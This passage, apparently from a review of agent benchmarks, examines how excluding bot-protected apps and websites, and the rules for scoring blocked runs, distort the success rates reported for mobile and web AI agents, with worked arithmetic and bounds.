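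The filter removed many English apps of this kind. No large English-language social network remained, so the low social scores must come mainly from Chinese apps. If Yang and colleagues are right about the cause, the same agents would probably have struggled with Facebook or Instagram even if those apps had not blocked them. In that case, the filter raised the English scores by removing both access blocks and difficult screens. Confirming this would require testing the missing apps, and the pattern may differ for newer models.

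The mix of languages also affected which model came first on ProBench. Only 75 of its 217 tasks are in English, whereas SPA-Bench splits its tasks evenly between English and Chinese. Gemini completed 37.3% of ProBench's English tasks and 41.5% of its Chinese ones, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 53.3% of the English tasks and 28.2% of the Chinese ones. Gemini led overall, by 40.1% to 36.9%, but if each language had counted for half of the score, Qwen would have led by about 40.8% to 39.4%.

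That difference is too small to show that Qwen was the better agent. The filter is also only one cause of the imbalance, since Yang and colleagues wrote fewer tasks per English app. But when two models have such different strengths, removing more apps in one language than in the other can change which model ranks higher.

### Exclusion without a rule about bots

Most benchmark builders don't mention bot detection when they explain how they chose their apps. They can still end up without protected apps, because services that block automation rarely have the features they look for.

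For *AndroidWorld*, Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) looked for apps that need no login and keep their data on the phone. They found them in F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, and among the apps that come with Android. The benchmark has 116 tasks in 20 apps, such as sending text messages in Simple SMS Messenger and making appointments in Simple Calendar Pro. The app of a bank or delivery service could hardly meet these conditions, since the company needs to know who the customer is and keeps its records on its own servers. The conditions also rule out many online apps that have no defences against bots.

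Rawles and colleagues tried to reflect what people use. They looked at popular categories in app stores and chose mostly apps with more than a million downloads. They also included some less popular apps with typical designs, such as Simple Calendar Pro, which resembles Google Calendar.

They accept that it would be good to test on currently popular apps, but argue that open-source apps are often harder for agents because their interfaces are less polished. In one failed run, the agent kept looking for a button to delete all notes at once. A popular app might well have had one, but this app didn't, and the agent never realised that it had to delete the notes one by one.

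Leaving out commercial apps may not always make a benchmark easier. M3A, an agent that Rawles and colleagues built, completed 30.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld. It later completed 64.0% of the single-app English tasks in SPA-Bench, many of them in commercial apps. The comparison is weak evidence because the tasks and scoring methods are so different, but it suggests that an agent may score lower on open-source apps than on commercial apps that don't block it. Neither score measures how often commercial apps block the agent.

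Other benchmarks took a similar approach. DroidTask, which accompanied *AutoDroid* (2023), has 158 tasks in 13 apps, mostly contacts, camera and calendar tools from F-Droid. Its builders planned to release a snapshot of the whole test phone so that other researchers could restore it exactly. *AndroidLab* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 138 tasks in nine apps on ready-made virtual phones. Yang and colleagues describe those apps as offline and static.

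Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced AndroidArena, a benchmark with 221 tasks in 13 apps, in *Understanding the Weakness of Large Language Model Agents within a Complex Android Environment*. They describe the apps as pre-installed Google apps, although the list also includes Firefox. They say they chose these apps because they work smoothly with Android and provide essential services, and they don't mention protection against bots.

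AndroidArena includes online apps such as Gmail, Google Drive and YouTube, but almost all of its apps are made by Google. An agent could therefore do well on every task without using a shopping, banking or social network app that might block it.

The exclusions in Bai, Deng and colleagues' *RecreationWorld* (2026) are more explicit. This benchmark, from the Chinese company Alibaba, tests whether an agent can explore a working app and then write code that reproduces it. That is a different skill from operating an app for a user, but the builders had to make similar choices. For the Android part, they began with open-source projects and rejected any that required a login, depended on network services or could not run in an isolated emulator. They kept 50 apps, none of which requests permission to use the internet.

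Bai and colleagues changed the code of some apps to remove permission requests, update notices and other interruptions at first use. They rejected web pages that showed a login wall or a dialog blocking the content. They acknowledge that their preference for fixed environments limits how well the benchmark covers live services.

### The same app with easier tasks

A benchmark can also keep a protected app but leave out the tasks most likely to trigger its checks. One-time codes and identity checks often appear when someone signs in, pays or changes an account. If the benchmark's tasks only involve searching and reading, the agent may rarely encounter them.

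Amazon, for example, is in both SPA-Bench and ProBench, but with different tasks. In SPA-Bench's harder Amazon tasks, the agent has to put goods in the shopping cart, while in ProBench it looks up prices, product descriptions and reviews. On Google Play, the agent has to give WhatsApp a five-star review in SPA-Bench but only sort the existing reviews in ProBench. Yang and colleagues don't say that they chose simpler actions to avoid security checks, and there are good reasons not to post reviews from a test account. Whatever the motive, a success rate on these tasks is little evidence of whether Amazon would let the agent buy something.

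Benchmarks can test actions that change something on live services. *ClawBench* (2026) does so on 144 services, with measures to prevent unwanted consequences.

### What readers can find out

Of the four benchmarks below, only ProBench has an explicit rule about anti-automation.

| Benchmark | How the builders chose apps | Apps kept | Are removals counted? | Are removed apps named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
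| ProBench | From SPA-Bench's list, without English apps that fail on emulators or any apps with anti-automation mechanisms | 34 | The total follows from SPA-Bench's list, but there is no count for each rule | No, though readers can work out the English ones |
| AndroidWorld | Open-source and system apps that need no login and store data on the phone | 20 | No | No |
| AndroidArena | Google apps that come with the phone, plus Firefox | 13 | No | No |
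| RecreationWorld, Android part | Open-source apps that need no login or network services and run in an isolated emulator | 50 | No | No |

ProBench looks the most selective in this table mainly because readers can see how many apps it lost. Yang and colleagues began with 68 named apps and removed half. The builders of the other benchmarks chose from much larger pools. Rawles and colleagues mention that Android has more than two million apps, so it would mean little to say that they removed all but 20. They could still have named the popular apps they considered and explained why each was unsuitable. Without that information, a reader can see that AndroidWorld has no delivery app but can't tell whether its builders tried one.

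### Do the builders' reasons require exclusion?

Benchmark builders who choose simple, self-contained apps usually want fair comparisons between agents. They want to start every agent from the same state, run many tests at once, score them automatically and know that a failure was the agent's fault. These are good aims, but not all of them require excluding protected apps.

The case for excluding protected apps is strongest when every run of a task must start from exactly the same state. AndroidWorld uses one version of Android and a fixed version of each app, and sets the phone's clock to 15:34 UTC on October 15, 2023 before every task. If the task is to send a text message, a program first empties the phone's message database. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) credits this design with allowing deterministic resets, which return the phone to the same state each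 time. Testers can't reset Instagram this way because they don't control its servers. The same is true of online apps without bot detection, so the need for exact repeatability is a reason to avoid live services in general, not protected apps in particular.

Testers who can accept a less exact match can still limit the effect of one run on the next. Chen and colleagues reset some things by hand. They also used different names and items in related tasks, so that a folder created in one task would not affect the next. Live content could still change between runs, as it can in every online app in a live benchmark.

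Running many tests at once costs more on physical phones than on emulators, and a laboratory that switches to phones can no longer restore snapshots. It may also need more accounts, since some apps limit how many devices can be logged in to one account. Chen and colleagues nevertheless used physical phones for apps that did not work well on emulators. A small team may have good reason not to spend the money, but an app that fails on an emulator doesn't necessarily block agents on the phones people own.

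Automatic scoring is also easier without commercial apps. In AndroidWorld, a program can check the message database to see whether the right text went to the right number. Rawles and colleagues prefer this to slow human judges and less reliable language models. But SPA-Bench and ProBench score commercial apps from screenshots, and AndroidArena compares the agent's actions with a person's, including in Gmail and YouTube. These methods make mistakes, so a builder who wants to cover more kinds of app has to accept less accurate scores.

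An automatic judge that relies on screenshots does not work on apps that block them. Agents can still be tested on these apps if a person looks at the phone to check the result, but this is slow.

Perhaps the best reason to exclude protected apps in particular is to ensure that failures can be traced to the agent. Bai and colleagues had a person confirm that every web page they scored displayed properly offline, so that a low score would reflect the agent's work and not a fault in the original page. A researcher studying how well agents read screens has a similar reason to avoid an app that might log the agent out at any moment, since a logout would lower the agent's score for a reason unrelated to how well it reads.

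Even in a closed environment, a failure may not be the agent's fault, so builders have to investigate some failures whichever apps they choose. During AndroidWorld's development, six volunteers helped find more than 30 bugs, which the team then fixed. Two software engineers later attempted the tasks by hand and succeeded 80% of the time, failing mostly because they misread instructions or made small mistakes. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* points out that AndroidWorld doesn't automatically check that every randomly generated version of a task is possible.

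Benchmark builders could also repeat failed tasks by hand to check whether the app had blocked the agent, and record suspected blocks separately from other failures. This wouldn't settle every case, but it would let readers estimate the agent's success rate both on the apps it could reach and on all the apps in the test.

Even when builders are right to exclude apps, they can still publish a list of the ones they rejected. The list would need to include the reason for each rejection, the device they used and the date. Builders who have already tried the apps would have most of this in their notes.

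## How blocked runs are scored

Some protected services remain in live benchmarks. The testers may want them there, or a site may start blocking agents after it has been chosen. The testers then have to decide how to handle a blocked run. They can score it as a failure, remove the task, try again later, or let a person clear the check so the agent can continue.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. Services block it on 20 of them, and it solves 48 of the other 80. Its score is 48% if the testers count blocks as failures and 60% if they drop the blocked tasks. If a person clears the bot checks on those 20 tasks and the agent then solves 10 of them, the score is 58%. The effect of retrying depends on how many of the blocks are temporary. In the table's example, eight of them disappear on a second attempt, and the agent solves five of those tasks.

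| What happens after a block | Tasks solved | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run counts as a failure | 48 of 100 | 48% | How often the agent finishes a task alone |
| The testers remove the task | 48 of 80 | 60% | How well the agent does where services let it in |
| The testers retry, and count the remaining blocks as failures | 53 of 100 | 53% | How often the agent finishes alone if it can try again |
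| A person clears the check | 58 of 100 | 58% | How often the agent finishes with a person at hand |

For this set of tasks, the agent's overall success rate is 48% and its reachable success rate is 60%. The 58% figure is neither of these, because a person did part of the work.

### Which rule suits which test

Counting blocked runs as failures is useful to someone who plans to run an agent unsupervised. It is less useful to developers, because it mixes faults they can fix with blocks outside their control. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs of its small web agent and found that nine had met a CAPTCHA or another access barrier. The automatic judge marked these nine as failures, although the agent had correctly recognised the block.

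If testers don't label blocked runs, they may have to guess why a score is low. Microsoft researchers tested seven web agents for *Fara-7B* (2025), and all seven agents did badly on real-estate tasks, with success rates from 9% to 34%. The researchers believe the sites' bot defences were responsible, but the success rates alone can't confirm this.

Removing blocked tasks makes more sense when the aim is to compare how well agents read pages and choose actions. In *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 139 popular websites for a benchmark of long tasks that span several sites. Before writing any tasks, they removed the sites that block automation or require a login, leaving 108, so that they wouldn't mistake an access barrier for a lack of ability. Testers who remove tasks after seeing the results have to be more careful, because it is tempting to blame a block for an agent's own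 failure.

*Back to Basics* (2026), by a University of Utah team, gives a rule for excluding sites that block agents. The team ran two versions of an agent on Online-Mind2Web, a live benchmark with 300 tasks on 136 websites. It removed a site if at least half of the runs there ended with the agent reporting a bot check or denied access. A CAPTCHA on a login or sign-up page didn't count, because the task might not need an account. The rule removed nine sites and their 20 tasks. The team used the remaining 280 tasks for every agent, and also ran one agent on both the full and filtered sets.

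The Utah team removed whole sites rather than single runs. Removing single runs would have given an agent that triggered more checks a shorter and perhaps easier test than the others. The threshold is crude, though, for sites with few tasks. The team removed phys.org, where one of two runs was blocked, but kept apartments.com, where five of 16 were.

Retrying is best for temporary problems. The Fara-7B researchers restarted a run up to five times if a dropped connection or a page timeout had stopped it. They never retried a run in which the agent had given a wrong answer or run out of steps, and they counted a task as wrong if the agent still couldn't finish it after the retries. When they added retries to the system that produced Fara-7B's training data, that system's success rate on the WebVoyager benchmark rose from 49% to 53%.

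This rule may treat two kinds of blocked runs differently. If the site never loads the page, the run may qualify for a retry, but if the site shows a CAPTCHA and the agent stops to report it, the run is complete and counts as a failure.

Human help suits tests of assistants whose users are nearby. OpenAI's web agent Operator is designed to turn to the user when it meets a CAPTCHA form, according to OpenAI's *computer using agent*. A score that includes such help is a poor guide to how the agent would perform with no user present, so some testers don't give credit for it. *RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) counts a run as a failure once the agent has handed it to a person. Human help is also useless when a page denies access without offering a challenge, so testers who allow it need a second rule for those runs.

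Testers can also move a task to another service. For *Surfer 2* (2025), the developer H Company dealt with blocking partly by switching Google-dependent WebVoyager tasks to Bing. This keeps the tasks in the test, but the score no longer reflects whether Google would have blocked the agent.

### The WebVoyager audit

WebVoyager, published in 2024, has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, Booking.com and GitHub. Several companies have used it to present new web agents. The benchmark was meant to exclude sites that trigger CAPTCHAs, but some of its sites, such as Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, now occasionally show them or deny access.

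Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Emergence WebVoyager*. Two annotators independently checked whether each of the 643 tasks had a clear aim and a clear definition of success. The researchers also compared how earlier evaluations had used the benchmark. They found 11 shortcomings, some in the wording of the tasks and others in how people ran the tests.

The table below gives the 11 published results they compared. The number of tasks for Operator comes from OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025).

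| Agent | Tasks used | What a blocked run counted as | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's own agent, using screenshots | 643 | Unknown | 57% |
| Wilbur | 643 | Failure | 53% |
| Agent-E | 643 | Failure | 73.2% |
| Agent-E with automatic checking of its work | 643 | Failure | 81.2% |
| Runner H | Unknown | Unknown | 67% |
| Browser Use | 588 | Unknown | 89% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | Unknown | 85.8% |
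| Convergence | 640 | Unknown | 82% |
| Project Mariner | Unknown | Unknown | 83.5% |
| Project Mariner with tree search | Unknown | Unknown | 90.5% |
| Operator | 608 | Unknown | 87% |

The rule for scoring blocked runs is known for only three of the results. The audit could establish the country for only three: India for the two Agent-E tests and the United States for Runner H. Judging also varied, from a single automatic check to a vote among three people. Ranking the agents by the last column therefore means comparing results from several different tests.

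The missing tasks weren't necessarily blocked. The companies described them as "impossible", "invalid" or "obsolete", and some had expired. More than 75 of the original tasks contain fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali in January 2024.

Akkil and colleagues object that many of the 55 tasks Browser Use removed as impossible were only difficult, but they don't say how many. Browser Use's agent succeeded on 89% of the remaining 588 tasks, or about 523. If it had failed all 55 removed tasks, its success rate on the full set would have been 81%.

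Skyvern's developers removed only eight tasks but made others easier. One task asked for a chocolate chip cookie recipe with a five-star rating, which might take several pages of search results to find. They changed the requirement to at least 4.5 stars. A change like this doesn't affect the number of tasks, so readers can detect it only by comparing the wording.

Akkil and colleagues recommend that when a task becomes impossible, the benchmark's maintainers remove it for everyone and recalculate all earlier scores. This would be fair, but WebVoyager's creators haven't actively maintained the benchmark. Other teams keep making their own versions, with about 595 tasks for Fara-7B, 590 for Surfer 2 and 536 for the Utah study.

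### Emergence AI's rules

The audit also produced a replacement benchmark with 535 tasks. A person may help only if the agent meets a CAPTCHA on a website that the task requires. Testers may retry a run only if something external clearly caused the failure, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage. They may not retry after mistakes in reasoning or navigation, or after a bug in the agent's own software.

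These rules are designed to separate the agent's ability from the behaviour of the websites, which makes them reasonable for comparing agents but wrong for predicting how often an unattended agent will finish its work.

Each task in the new version also names the website that the agent has to use, and an answer from any other site counts as a failure. In the original, an agent that couldn't get into one site could look for the answer on another and still pass, so a block might not have affected its score.

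All five authors list an affiliation with Emergence AI, a company with a commercial interest in the comparison. Its agent, Agent-E, accounts for two of the three results that count blocks as failures. Criticizing competitors for removing tasks makes Agent-E's scores on all 643 tasks look better. The authors tested Operator, a competitor, on their new benchmark but gave no score for Agent-E.

They also list Operator's judging method as unknown, although OpenAI had published it along with the number of tasks removed. Readers can still check the basis of their main criticism, because the different task counts are public and OpenAI had itself warned that results might not be comparable when evaluators removed different tasks.

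### Operator's 87% and 68.6%

OpenAI reported in January 2025 that Operator's underlying model completed 87% of WebVoyager tasks. Akkil and colleagues measured a success rate of 68.6% for Operator on their new version of the benchmark. Operator succeeded on every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com.

OpenAI removed 35 tasks, which is too few to explain the difference of more than 18 percentage points between its score for Operator and Emergence AI's, even if all 35 were blocked tasks that Emergence AI put back. If Operator had failed all of them, its score on the full 643 tasks would still have been about 82%.

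The rules for human help also make blocking an unlikely explanation for the gap. Akkil and colleagues allowed a person to clear CAPTCHAs and let testers retry after external failures, so blocks should have lowered Operator's score relatively little in their test. OpenAI doesn't say how it scored any blocked runs among its 608 tasks. If it counted them as failures, removing them would raise the 87% and widen the gap. Some failures in the newer test may still have been blocks that neither a person nor a retry could fix, particularly on sites with low scores, but Akkil and colleagues don't report how many.

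The tasks themselves were different, because Akkil and colleagues replaced some of the original ones with harder ones. They judged that about 15% of the originals were too easy to test a web agent properly, since a language model might already know the answer or find it with a simple search. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar weakness. A simple agent built for that study, which only searched Google and opened a result, solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

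OpenAI scored the runs automatically with GPT-4o, while Akkil and colleagues had two researchers review each task. Xue and colleagues tried WebVoyager's automatic method, also with GPT-4o, on Operator's runs in Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark they had built. It agreed with human judges only 76.7% of the time. Across the agents they tested, it often marked failed runs as successful because it relied on false statements in the agent's final answer.

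On WebVoyager itself, Fara-7B scored 73.5% with the automatic judge, but only 62% when an outside company ran it again and had people check the results. If the automatic judge inflated Operator's score by the same amount, that could explain more than half of the gap. The comparison is rough because the judge's error varies between agents and the 62% comes from separate runs.

Two other tests also produced scores well below 87%. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web according to human judges, although Xue and colleagues had tried to exclude sites protected by CAPTCHAs. *Fara-7B* reports that computer-use-preview, the developer version of OpenAI's model, scored 70.9% in late 2025 on the paper's own selection of WebVoyager tasks. An automatic GPT-4o judge scored the runs, which were limited to 100 steps per task instead of OpenAI's default of 200 and used a different browser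 set-up. A low score is therefore possible even without human judges or Emergence AI's new tasks.

To find out how much each difference contributed, researchers would have to vary one at a time. They could start by having people rescore OpenAI's original runs, which would remove the effect of the automatic judge without rerunning Operator.

### Why another laboratory may get a different score

Whether a site blocks an agent depends partly on who is testing it. At the University of Utah, 93% of runs on Cambridge Dictionary ended with the agent reporting a security check, compared with at most 2.4% on each of WebVoyager's other 14 sites. The team concluded that the dictionary was blocking the team's network and removed the site's 43 remaining tasks. H Company kept Cambridge Dictionary in its version of the benchmark.

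*WebFovea* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different live benchmark. Sixteen of the benchmark's 100 public tasks were on sites that the researchers couldn't reach from their network. They don't say whether bot detection was the cause, but a lab on another network might have been able to attempt those tasks.

Suppose two laboratories test the same agent on the same 100 tasks, and it solves 60% of the tasks it can reach. Apps block the agent on five tasks in the first laboratory and 20 in the second. If both laboratories count blocked tasks as failures, the first reports 57% and the second 48%. If both exclude blocked tasks, each reports 60%. With a real agent, even those two scores would probably differ, because the laboratories would be scoring different sets of tasks, and some tasks are harder than others.

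The country an agent connects from can affect a task even if the site lets the agent in. Akkil and colleagues note that ESPN may show or hide sports on its home page depending on the visitor's location, and that sites in the European Union may show a cookie notice that the agent must deal with first. They recommend running their benchmark from the United States, which makes scores easier to compare but less informative for users elsewhere.

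Bot checks can also become more frequent during a test. The Utah researchers found that checks increased with the number of requests from one address, so on Online-Mind2Web they ran only one task at a time on each site and waited two minutes before starting the next.

The browser set-up also affects success rates, though the size of the effect varies. When the Fara-7B researchers changed how they hosted the browser for collecting training data, the share of successful shopping runs rose from 9% to 35%, but the gain on WebVoyager was only two percentage points. They describe the change as a way to manage browser sessions more consistently, so fewer blocks may explain only part of the improvement.

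Sites also change their defences over time. Xue and colleagues excluded sites with strong bot protection when they built Online-Mind2Web in 2025. In 2026, the BrowserForge researchers still met access walls in nine of the 100 runs they examined, and the Utah team found nine sites that met its rule for removal. Some of these sites may have added protection since 2025, and others may have blocked only certain networks from the start.

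The Fara-7B paper reports the average of three runs on each live benchmark because scores varied so much. Averaging helps with intermittent blocks, but if a site rejects the laboratory's network every time, all three runs will fail. Repeating the test from a second network would be a better check.

Xu and colleagues recommend publishing the test date with the score, and Akkil and colleagues recommend publishing videos or screenshots of every step. Any record of blocked runs should also include the network's country and the browser set-up.

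## The arithmetic of leaving protected apps out

Testers can record blocked runs only in the apps they try. When they drop an app before the test, readers need another way to judge how much leaving it out changed the success rate. Calculating that change takes three numbers, and testers usually publish only one of them.

### How far the score is off

Let *p* be the share of the tasks people want done that are in protected apps. Let *s₀* be the agent's success rate in open apps, meaning all the others, and *s₁* its success rate in protected apps, counting refusals as failures. Then:

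overall success = (1 − *p*) × *s₀* + *p* × *s₁*

Testers who leave out the protected apps publish *s₀*, which exceeds overall success by:

overstatement = *p* × (*s₀* − *s₁*)

Suppose 30% of the tasks are in protected apps, and the agent completes 70% of tasks in open apps but only 20% in protected ones. Its overall success rate is 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.20, or 55%. A benchmark that leaves out the protected apps would give it a score of 70%, which is 15 points too high.

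Household surveys have the same problem with people they never reach. Lepkowski, in *Non-observation error in household surveys in developing countries*, explains that the bias depends on how many people a survey misses and how much they differ from the people it covers. Similarly, a benchmark's error is large only if both *p* and the gap between the two success rates are large. If the agent did equally well in both kinds of app, leaving out the protected ones would not change the score. If it did better in protected apps, as it might if they were easy to use and rarely blocked it, the published score would be too low.

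### Bounds when nobody has tested the protected apps

Testers who never ran the agent in protected apps don't know *s₁*, but it must be between 0 and 1. In the example, overall success is therefore between 49%, if the agent fails every task in protected apps, and 79%, if it completes them all.

Economists call these worst-case bounds because they involve no assumptions about the missing results, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives them for any random sample in which some outcomes are missing. The data show the rate among the observed cases and the share of cases that is missing, but the rate among the missing cases could be anything from 0 to 1. The distance between the bounds therefore equals the missing share, which is 30 points here. Testing more tasks in open apps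 would make *s₀* more precise but leave the bounds 30 points apart.

Anyone who reads the published 70% as overall success assumes that *s₁* equals *s₀*. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", meaning that whether a result is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. Manski argues that the assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is especially hard to defend when testers dropped apps because those apps interfere with agents.

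Critics usually object that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar approach to missing survey answers in 1954, but by 1977 he had played it down for this reason. Manski replies that if the bounds are wide, researchers should accept that they can't draw strong conclusions. They can add assumptions to narrow the bounds, but the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the result.

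For example, testers could assume that the agent does no better in protected apps than in open ones, which would narrow the range to between 49% and 70%. Or they could run a small trial that records only whether each run was blocked, without judging whether the agent did the tasks correctly. If the trial showed that protected apps block 60% of runs, *s₁* could not exceed 40%, and overall success would be between 49% and 61%.

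Some AI researchers already publish such bounds for results that are missing for technical reasons. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), which tests how well models recognise structure in images, gives a range of 51.4% to 51.6% for a GPT model that failed to return one of 500 responses. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) reports three scores for a set of 4,320 reasoning tasks: 85.36% on the tasks with complete answers, 83.54% if all missing answers count as wrong, and 85.67% if they all count as right. The ranges are narrow because only about 0.2% of the answers are missing in the first paper and 2% in the second.

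ProBench is missing much more, since it kept only half of the apps on SPA-Bench's list. If every app on the list counts equally, and the best agent's 40.1% is the success rate for the half that stayed, success on the full list could be between 20% and 70%. The calculation doesn't depend on why each app was missing.

### Two agents can change places

Leaving out protected apps can also put the wrong agent first. Suppose agent A completes 70% of tasks in open apps and 10% in protected ones, while agent B completes 65% and 40%. A benchmark with only open apps will rank A higher. But each percentage point added to *p*, the share of tasks in protected apps, lowers A's overall success rate by 0.60 points and B's by only 0.25. B overtakes A once *p* exceeds 1/7, or about 14%. When *p* is 30%, B leads by 57.5% to 52%.

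The threshold is A's lead in open apps divided by the sum of that lead and B's lead in protected apps, here 5 / (5 + 30). Agents could well differ this much in protected apps, because some retailers have agreements with one agent's maker and block other agents.

If nobody has tested either agent in protected apps, A's five-point lead is much less secure. In the worst case for A, it fails every task in those apps and B completes them all. A is therefore certain to be ahead only if *p* is below about 4.8%.

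*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) proposes calculating how much weight would have to move from one group of tasks to another before two agents swapped places in the ranking. This requires results for both agents in every group involved. If one agent has no runs in a group that matters, Huang labels the comparison "unsupported". A benchmark of open apps has no runs in protected ones, so it would have to label any claim about overall success the same way.

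In the leaderboards Huang examined, close comparisons were more often unresolved than reversed. The top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, form 45 pairs. When Huang gave each software project equal weight, five pairs had a clear winner, one was sensitive to the change in weights, and 39 were too close to call. But every agent could attempt tasks in every project. Protected apps may produce larger differences, because bot detection can block one agent from an app completely while another gets in.

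### Refusals and harder tasks

An agent may do worse in protected apps because the apps block it or because their tasks are harder. Social apps, for example, are often protected, and they were among the hardest for ProBench's agents even after the filtering.

The example from the start of this section could come from the following 100 tasks:

| Tasks people want done | Number | In the benchmark? | Completed |
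|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tools, open apps | 50 | Yes | 39 |
| Shopping, open apps | 20 | Yes | 10 |
| Shopping, protected apps | 30 | No | 6 |

The published score is 49 out of 70, or 70%, and overall success is 55%. Suppose the protected shops block 18 of their 30 tasks, and the agent completes half of the other 12, the same rate as in the open shops. Without blocking, the agent would have completed 15 of the 30, and overall success would have been 64%. So six points of the 15-point overstatement come from the difficulty of shopping tasks, and nine come from blocking.

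Testers can correct for the six points by reweighting. Shopping makes up 20 of the benchmark's 70 tasks, but half of the tasks people want. If testers weight each category's success rate by how often people want such tasks, they get half of 78% plus half of 50%, or 64%. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) recommends publishing a score weighted by actual use, along with a measure of how much success varies between types of task.

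Reweighting doesn't remove the nine points caused by refusals, because the open shops don't refuse the agent. It also corrects properly for difficulty only if the shops in the benchmark resemble the missing ones. If the agent could complete only 30% of tasks in the protected shops even without blocks, difficulty would account for 12 points, but reweighting would still remove only six. In ProBench's English tasks, Amazon would have to represent eBay and Temu. No app would be left in the category that contains Facebook and Instagram, so that category couldn't be given more weight.

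Category may also be the wrong way to group apps. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, found that whether a popular website blocks automated browsers depends mainly on which company hosts or protects it. They argue that sampling can't correct for this, because researchers can't tell which provider a site uses before they visit it. That seems too strong, since Gundelach and his colleagues identified providers from public records of internet addresses. But even a tester who knew every site's provider would have no results from the sites that block the agent.

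### Fewer apps and wider margins of error

Dropping apps also makes a success rate less precise. Tasks in the same app share its menus, layout and login, so an agent that can't find the search box in a shopping app may fail every task there. Ten tasks in one app therefore provide less evidence about performance in other apps than ten tasks in ten different apps.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which are larger when results within a group resemble each other. If every result in a group is the same, the group counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

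For apps with the same number of tasks, *m*, the calculation is simple. Let *r* be the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same app. The ordinary variance, which is the square of the standard error, has to be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. The table shows 95% margins of error for an agent that scores 70%, assuming a correlation of 0.3:

| Apps | Tasks | Margin if results are independent | Margin if results within an app are alike |
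|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | ±6.4 points | ±9.4 points |
| 20 | 200 | ±6.4 points | ±12.2 points |
| 20 | 100 | ±9.0 points | ±13.3 points |

Testers who drop half of their apps can't fully make up for it by writing twice as many tasks for the rest. The correlation of 0.3 is an illustration, and testers would need to estimate the actual value from their own results.

The wider margins apply when the apps serve as a sample of a larger group, such as all shopping apps. For a claim about those 20 apps alone, the choice of apps adds no uncertainty. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes how to check whether grouping affects the results of programming benchmarks, whose tasks come from a limited number of software projects. Researchers can recalculate the results many times, drawing tasks at random from the whole set, from within each project, or in a way that shifts all of a project's tasks together.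 If the three methods produce similar results, the grouping has little effect. The same check would work for tasks grouped by app.

### When leaving apps out does no harm

Excluding protected apps is fine if the testers claim only to measure success on apps the agent can reach. The result is misleading if someone presents it as the share of everyday tasks the agent can do. Lepkowski describes the same problem in surveys that leave out people in institutions but whose final reports describe the whole country.

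Success in open apps equals reachable success only if protected apps block every run. In the 100-task example, the agent could attempt 12 tasks in the protected shops and completed six of them. Its reachable success, the success rate on all the tasks it could attempt, was therefore 55 out of 82, or 67%, slightly below the published 70%.

The omission also matters little when *p* is small. If only 2% of wanted tasks are in protected apps, a score of 70% can't overstate overall success by more than 1.4 percentage points. *p* varies from person to person, and is zero for someone who wants an agent only for calendar and notes apps that don't block it.

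### How many wanted tasks are in protected apps?

There are several published figures that might seem to answer this question, but none of them measures *p*.

Cloudflare's share of all websites is the easiest figure to find. It was 22.7% in May 2026, and W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Cloudflare for websites* (2026) put it at 23.9% in July. But a site can use Cloudflare without blocking agents. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that only 107 of 1,875 popular sites on Cloudflare had its Block AI Bots setting turned on in October 2024. More recently, Gundelach and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular domains with four automated browser set-ups, and 37% of the sites on Cloudflare blocked at least one. Sites can also block agents without Cloudflare. In the same study, 26% of sites on Akamai, another large provider, blocked at least one set-up.

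Gundelach and colleagues were blocked on 15% of the 10,000 domains when they ran Chromium without a visible window, and on about 7% with each of the other three set-ups. The 10,000 include more than 2,000 domains that failed for technical reasons. Among visits that either loaded a page or were blocked, the rates were about 22% and 10%. The researchers attribute the blocking to bot detection on 82% of the blocked sites. However, they opened only home pages, from a single datacentre in Germany, and used conventional automated browsers instead of AI agents.

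Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, come closer to measuring how sites treat agents. In October 2026, they requested pages from 4,705 popular sites as an ordinary Chrome browser and again with only the declared name changed. When the declared name was ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page for someone, 21.2% of sites refused the request. The figure was 17.7% for Claude-User, Anthropic's equivalent, and 0.5% for a Firefox browser. In a sample of less popular sites, between 7.8% and 10.9% refused this kind of AI visitor.

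Many of these sites allow Anthropic's real fetcher. The researchers used it to try to retrieve 180 pages that sites had refused to serve to their imitation, and it received 77% of them. It did not request another 14% because of the sites' stated rules or for similar reasons, and sites blocked only 2%. An agent from a large company that can prove its identity may therefore have a much smaller *p* than one built by a university laboratory, even if people want both to do the same tasks.

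These studies also count every site equally, but *p* depends on how often people want to use each one. If three in ten of someone's tasks involve the same shopping site, that site's policy matters more than those of a thousand sites they never visit. A site may also let an agent read its prices but stop it at login or payment, which neither study would have detected.

Tasks that span several apps raise *p* further, because one block can stop the whole task. If 30% of apps are protected and a task needs three apps chosen at random, there is a 66% chance that at least one is protected. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* warns of a similar problem with missing answers. Its bounds were 2.14 points apart for single tasks and 3.33 points apart for a score based on pairs of tasks.

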